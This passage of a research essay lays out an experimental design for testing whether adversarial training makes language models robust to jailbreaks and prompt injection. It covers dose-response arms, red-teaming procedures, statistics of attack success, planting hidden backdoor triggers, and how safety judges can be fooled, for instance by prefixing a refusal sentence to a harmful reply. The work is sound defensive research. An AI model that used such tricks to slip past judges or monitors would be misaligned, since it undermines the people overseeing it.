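The first arm needs the extra ordinary tasks because otherwise the other arms might do better just from training for longer. The frozen attacker has to be skilled, unlike those in AdvGame's ablation and OpenAI's controlled experiments. A good choice would be the final attacker from a separate co-training run.

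When the team compares the arms at equal compute, the total should include the attacker's discarded drafts, the judge and the attacker's own training. The frozen-attacker arm's total then includes all the compute for training an attacker that it uses once, although a developer like OpenAI can reuse one attacker on several models. The team should therefore report the comparison twice, at equal total compute and at equal compute for the defender alone.

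### Raising the dose in tenfold steps

The three arms that train on attacks would each run at doses of 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and 1 million adversarial rollouts, with ordinary tasks filling the rest of the budget. At each dose, the midtraining arm would get as many documents as the same compute can process. The results would form a dose-response curve. A benefit that grows steadily with the dose is hard to explain by chance or by incidental differences between runs.

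One simple form for the curve is

$$\log_{10}\frac{\rho}{1-\rho} = c - b\,\log_{10} n$$

where ρ is the attack success rate, *n* the number of adversarial rollouts, and *c* and *b* are constants to fit. If *b* were 0.3, each tenfold step would halve the odds of a successful attack. A success rate of 40% at 1,000 rollouts would then fall to 25%, 14% and 8%. The real curve may look quite different. If it flattened after 10,000 rollouts, most of a larger budget would be wasted. If it fell only at the last step, small academic runs would be a poor guide to training at GPT-Red's scale.

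Each setting needs at least three runs because AdvGRPO's results varied so much from run to run. Four arms at four doses, plus the arm without adversarial training, make 51 runs. Self-RedTeam took about 12 GPU-hours for up to 39,000 outputs, so a million outputs would take about 300. If every run used that much compute, all 51 would take about 16,000 GPU-hours, less than one of the pretraining runs by Tice and colleagues. This estimate leaves out the shared post-training and the tests, and rollouts from browser agents would take far more compute than short chats.

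### Results that would count against the method

With this many arms, doses and tests, some comparison will favour adversarial training by luck. The team should therefore publish its criteria for failure before training starts. For co-training, these could be:

- At the highest dose, new attackers still break more than half as many scenarios as they do without adversarial training.
- The success rate falls for the attacker used in training but stays flat for the others.
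- The model completes over two percentage points fewer ordinary tasks, or its advantage disappears when compared with versions that refuse equally often.
- A frozen attacker, or midtraining, does as well for the same compute.

The last result would count against co-training in particular, since it would show that a cheaper or simpler method is enough. The thresholds are a matter of judgment, but the number of scenarios follows from them. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 20% to 10% at the usual 5% significance level, the team needs about

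$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.2\times 0.8 + 0.1\times 0.9)}{(0.2-0.1)^2} \approx 200$$

scenarios per arm. Using the same scenarios for every arm usually reduces this number. Gray Swan's contest had 41 scenarios, and Self-RedTeam's multi-turn test used 50 harmful behaviours, so both were small for this purpose.

### Attackers and domains that training left out

A new attacker has to develop attacks against each arm directly. In CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, the best existing attack on AgentDojo succeeded 11% of the time against an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. CAISI and British red-teamers then developed attacks for that model on a random subset of AgentDojo's office tasks and tested them on the rest, where the best new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The attacks also worked in three other environments, including banking and travel.

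The five-arm experiment could follow the same procedure, giving each arm the same number of queries and hours and using code names to hide which arm is which. The attackers should include people, an automated search, and an RL attacker built on a different family of models. The main comparison should leave out external filters, as Wallace and colleagues did in their copy of the contest, because a filter that blocks nearly everything would hide the differences between the arms.

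The team should also test the attacks found against each arm on all the other arms. In CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, attacks that had beaten the more robust models were particularly likely to work on weaker ones, but not the other way around. Using only attacks found against the arm without adversarial training would therefore make the trained arms look more robust than they are.

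Another control is to make the same request repeatedly without any attack. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sent 50 plain harmful requests to Llama 2. None succeeded when they sampled one reply per request. When they sampled 100, at least one reply succeeded for 50% of the requests according to a model judge, and for about 42% according to an informal check by hand. A jailbreak that gets 100 attempts should therefore have to beat the success rate of 100 plain attempts rather than zero. For prompt injection, the equivalent control is to run the agent on files that contain no injection and count how often it takes the harmful action anyway.

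The number of attempts can also reverse a comparison. On Vicuna, another open model, Nguyen and colleagues first found that a rewriting attack had a success rate of 64%, against 32% for a fictional-scenario attack. After they gave the fictional attack five attempts instead of one and cut the rewriting attack from five searches to one, the rewriting attack's rate fell to 16% and the fictional attack's rose to 66%. The ranking of two arms could also reverse as the attack budget grows, so the team should publish success rates over a range of budgets. According to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute says that results from tests of hacking ability need to be read alongside the compute used to obtain them.

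The team would test generalisation by leaving one domain, such as coding, out of the adversarial training but keeping it in the ordinary tasks, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6. The team should also report results for each attack goal separately. CAISI's average of 57% for one set of attacks covered both sending a harmless email and running a malicious program, which carry very different risks.

### Usefulness and persistence

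Evaluators should also test every arm on ordinary tasks, harmless requests that look suspicious, and ordinary tasks with an injection present. A plot of attack success against task success would show whether one arm is better on both measures or better on one and worse on the other.

To measure persistence, the team would fine-tune every arm on the same harmless material, such as customer-service conversations, and let the attackers try again at intervals. Harmless fine-tuning can weaken any model's safety training, so the right comparison is with the control arm after the same fine-tuning:

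$$K(t) = \frac{\rho_{\text{none}}(t)-\rho_{\text{arm}}(t)}{\rho_{\text{none}}(0)-\rho_{\text{arm}}(0)}$$

Here *K* is the share of the original advantage that remains after *t* steps of fine-tuning, ρ is the attack success rate, and "none" means the control arm, which had no adversarial training. Suppose attacks succeed 40% of the time against the control and 10% against the co-trained arm. If fine-tuning raises these rates to 45% and 30%, the gap shrinks from 30 points to 15, and half the advantage remains. A second version of the test could use a long stage of ordinary RL instead, since developers often add more RL.

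### Triggers that the trainers don't know about

A separate team would plant hidden triggers in copies of the starting checkpoint before the experiment branches into its arms. The triggers should be of different kinds, such as a fixed phrase, a date and a type of situation, because training may remove one kind and leave another. Some copies should contain no trigger, so that the trainers can't assume there is one to find. Running this only at the highest dose would add 15 runs for each set of triggers.

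The test again needs a control arm without adversarial training, because ordinary fine-tuning sometimes removed the backdoor in the Llama replication of *Sleeper Agents*. If that happened in every arm, the test couldn't show whether adversarial training had any effect. The planted behaviour has to survive in the control arm and become clearly rarer in the co-trained arm. The second team would then measure how often the behaviour appears with and without the trigger, including after the harmless fine-tuning, since some suppressed backdoors have come back.

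### How small failure rates add up

OpenAI's post announcing GPT-Red puts the success rate of its direct injections against GPT-5.6 Sol at 0.05%. The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* gives about 3.8% for stronger injections and notes that a sizable number would get through over hundreds or thousands of attempts. If every attempt were independent and had the same chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be:

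| Success rate per attempt | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 4.9% | 39% |
| 3.8% | 98% | almost 100% |

Repeating real attacks raises the success rate less than this, partly because some scenarios are much harder than others. Suppose an attack has a 1% chance of success in 5% of scenarios and no chance in the rest. The average is still 0.05%, but 100 attempts would break only 3.2% of scenarios, and 1,000 would break 5%, compared with 39% if every scenario had a 0.05% chance. CAISI's tests show a similar effect. When it repeated each of five attacks 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance, success would have been almost certain.

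Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, take this variation into account. They assume that the chance of success differs between requests according to a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1. For large numbers of attempts, this gives

$$\text{ASR}_N \approx 1-(1-\text{ASR}_n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}$$

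where ASRₙ is the share of requests that *n* attempts have broken, *N* is a larger number of attempts, and α depends on how many requests are nearly immune. If 100 attempts break 20% of requests and α is 0.1, then 1,000 attempts should break about 36%. From 100 attempts per request, Feng and colleagues predicted the results of 1,000 with an average error of under two percentage points, compared with 12 for a simpler method.

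Their formula covers an attacker that repeats the same procedure. It doesn't cover one that learns from its failures, whose chances can rise with each attempt. Attackers also learn from one another, and *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) simulates this. Once someone releases a universal jailbreak, which works on many different requests, later attempts proceed as though there were no safeguards. A single discovery can then make thousands of attempts succeed, which a calculation that treats attempts as independent would not predict.

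The useful statistic depends on the threat. If an attacker wants one company's data and can keep trying, it is the chance of at least one success. If a million agents each read a web page containing an injection once, the average success rate matters more, and a rate of 0.05% would mean about 500 hijacked agents. *The Great Pretender* (2026) counts a request as broken only if every attempt succeeds. That measures how reliable an attack is, but using it to measure safety would be dangerous, because a model that fails half the time would look almost perfect after ten attempts.

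### What zero failures can show

The calculation for Opus 5's 129 clean browser scenarios has a simple general form. With no successful attacks in *n* random trials, the 95% upper bound *p* on the success rate follows from

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

A developer needs about 6,000 trials without a successful attack to claim a success rate below 0.05%. If one attack succeeds, the upper bound on the rate rises to about 4.7/*n* for *n* trials, and the developer needs about 9,500 trials to make the same claim.

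The trials also have to be independent. Sixty attack attempts in each of 100 scenarios make 6,000 trials, but they sample only 100 scenarios. Even if every attempt fails, up to 3% of all such scenarios could still be vulnerable. According to NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, common ways of analysing benchmarks can confuse different notions of performance and misstate uncertainty. Treating these 6,000 attempts as 6,000 separate scenarios would make both mistakes.

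The bound applies only to the kind of attack in the sample. If a model resists stored attacks in six thousand trials, that is little evidence that it will resist a new attack written by someone who has studied it. In CAISI's test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted 89% of the old attacks but 19% of the new ones, although the model hadn't changed. A larger sample of the old attacks would only have made the 89% estimate more precise.

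### When the judge errs more often than the model

A judge's mistakes can easily outnumber a robust model's failures. The success rate *m* that the judge reports is

$$m = s\rho + f(1-\rho)$$

where ρ is the true rate, *s* the share of real successes the judge catches, and *f* the share of failed attacks it wrongly counts as successes. Suppose the true rate is 0.05% and the judge is right 99% of the time in both cases. It will report about 1.05%, and some 95% of the successes it reports will be mistakes. If the true rate doubled to 0.1%, the reported rate would rise only to 1.10%, so a large difference between two arms would almost disappear.

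A judge's false positives matter more when each goal is attempted many times. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a judge with a 1% false-positive rate would mark 39.5% of goals as broken after 50 failed attempts at each, if its mistakes were independent. After 100 failed attempts, the figure would be 63%.

One remedy is to solve the equation for the true rate:

$$\rho = \frac{m-f}{s-f}$$

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) estimates the judge's two accuracy rates from a set of answers that people have also labelled. This works for moderate success rates but not for one as low as 0.05%. Even with 10,000 labelled failures, an estimated false-positive rate of 1% has a standard error of 0.1 percentage points, twice the rate the team wants to measure.

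When successful attacks are rare, people should check every one the judge flags. In 6,000 trials, a 1% false-positive rate would produce only about 60 false reports to read. Missed successes are harder to find, because reading 300 of the other replies without finding one shows only that fewer than about 1% of those replies are missed successes. The team could mix known successful attacks into the judge's input and count how many it detects.

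This also helps to interpret OpenAI's 0.05%. Its graders can't have had a 1% false-positive rate on those attacks, or the reported attack success rate would have been at least about 1%. If grading errors skewed the figure, the graders more likely missed real successes.

Adversarial training can make a judge miss harmful replies more often. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) tested judges on human-labelled replies. Adding a refusal sentence before a harmful reply reversed the verdicts of general-purpose model judges in 39% to 88% of cases. A defender trained with such a judge could learn to begin with a refusal and then comply. A dedicated safety classifier resisted simple changes of wording much better, but an optimised attack on the classifier still reversed 21 of 30 confident verdicts. The paper recommends reporting the judge's precision and recall on human-labelled replies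 and testing the judge under attack.

The final judge should therefore differ from the one used in training, and people should check its accuracy on each arm separately. In Niloy and Rahaman (2026), *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, a rule-based judge gave attack success rates of 16.8% for Llama 3 and 40.8% for Llama 3.1, while a model judge gave 17.2% and 18.4%. The rule-based judge looked for refusal phrases with straight apostrophes, so it counted at least 49 of Llama 3.1's refusals with curly apostrophes as successful attacks. People haven't properly checked either judge, but the apostrophe error is clear. If adversarial training changed how a model phrases its refusals, the same error could look like a change in robustness.

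Judge errors can also change which attack looks strongest. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), a method that samples many variations of a prompt had the highest success rate before correction for the judge's precision and the lowest afterwards.

### Which parts are already within reach

Small teams have run many parts of this experiment separately. MAGIC compared a skilled frozen attacker with one that kept learning, Howe and colleagues varied how much adversarial training classifiers received, and Tice and colleagues tested whether the effects of midtraining survived harmless fine-tuning. *Sleeper Agents* tested adversarial training against a planted trigger. These studies used different models and measures, so their results can't be combined into one comparison.

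A well-funded academic group could run all five arms on a model with about 7 billion parameters. It would have to assemble its own protocol, because official guidance covers only parts of the problem. UK AISI's *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* gives a step-by-step plan for testing safeguards against misuse. The best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, leaves out red-teaming, agent testing and the interpretation of results.

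The small experiment couldn't show what happens at GPT-Red's scale, and only a large developer has the checkpoints and compute to find out. OpenAI used over 700,000 A100-equivalent GPU-hours on an automated search for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. An H200 is roughly three times as fast as an A100, so the 51 small runs would take about 50,000 A100-equivalent hours, or 7% of that search.

A developer wouldn't need all 51 runs at full size. Comparing two branches of one production model, one trained with GPT-Red's attacks and one without, would answer the most important question about OpenAI's programme. OpenAI could give outside testers both branches under code names, and the testers could measure the difference without access to GPT-Red.
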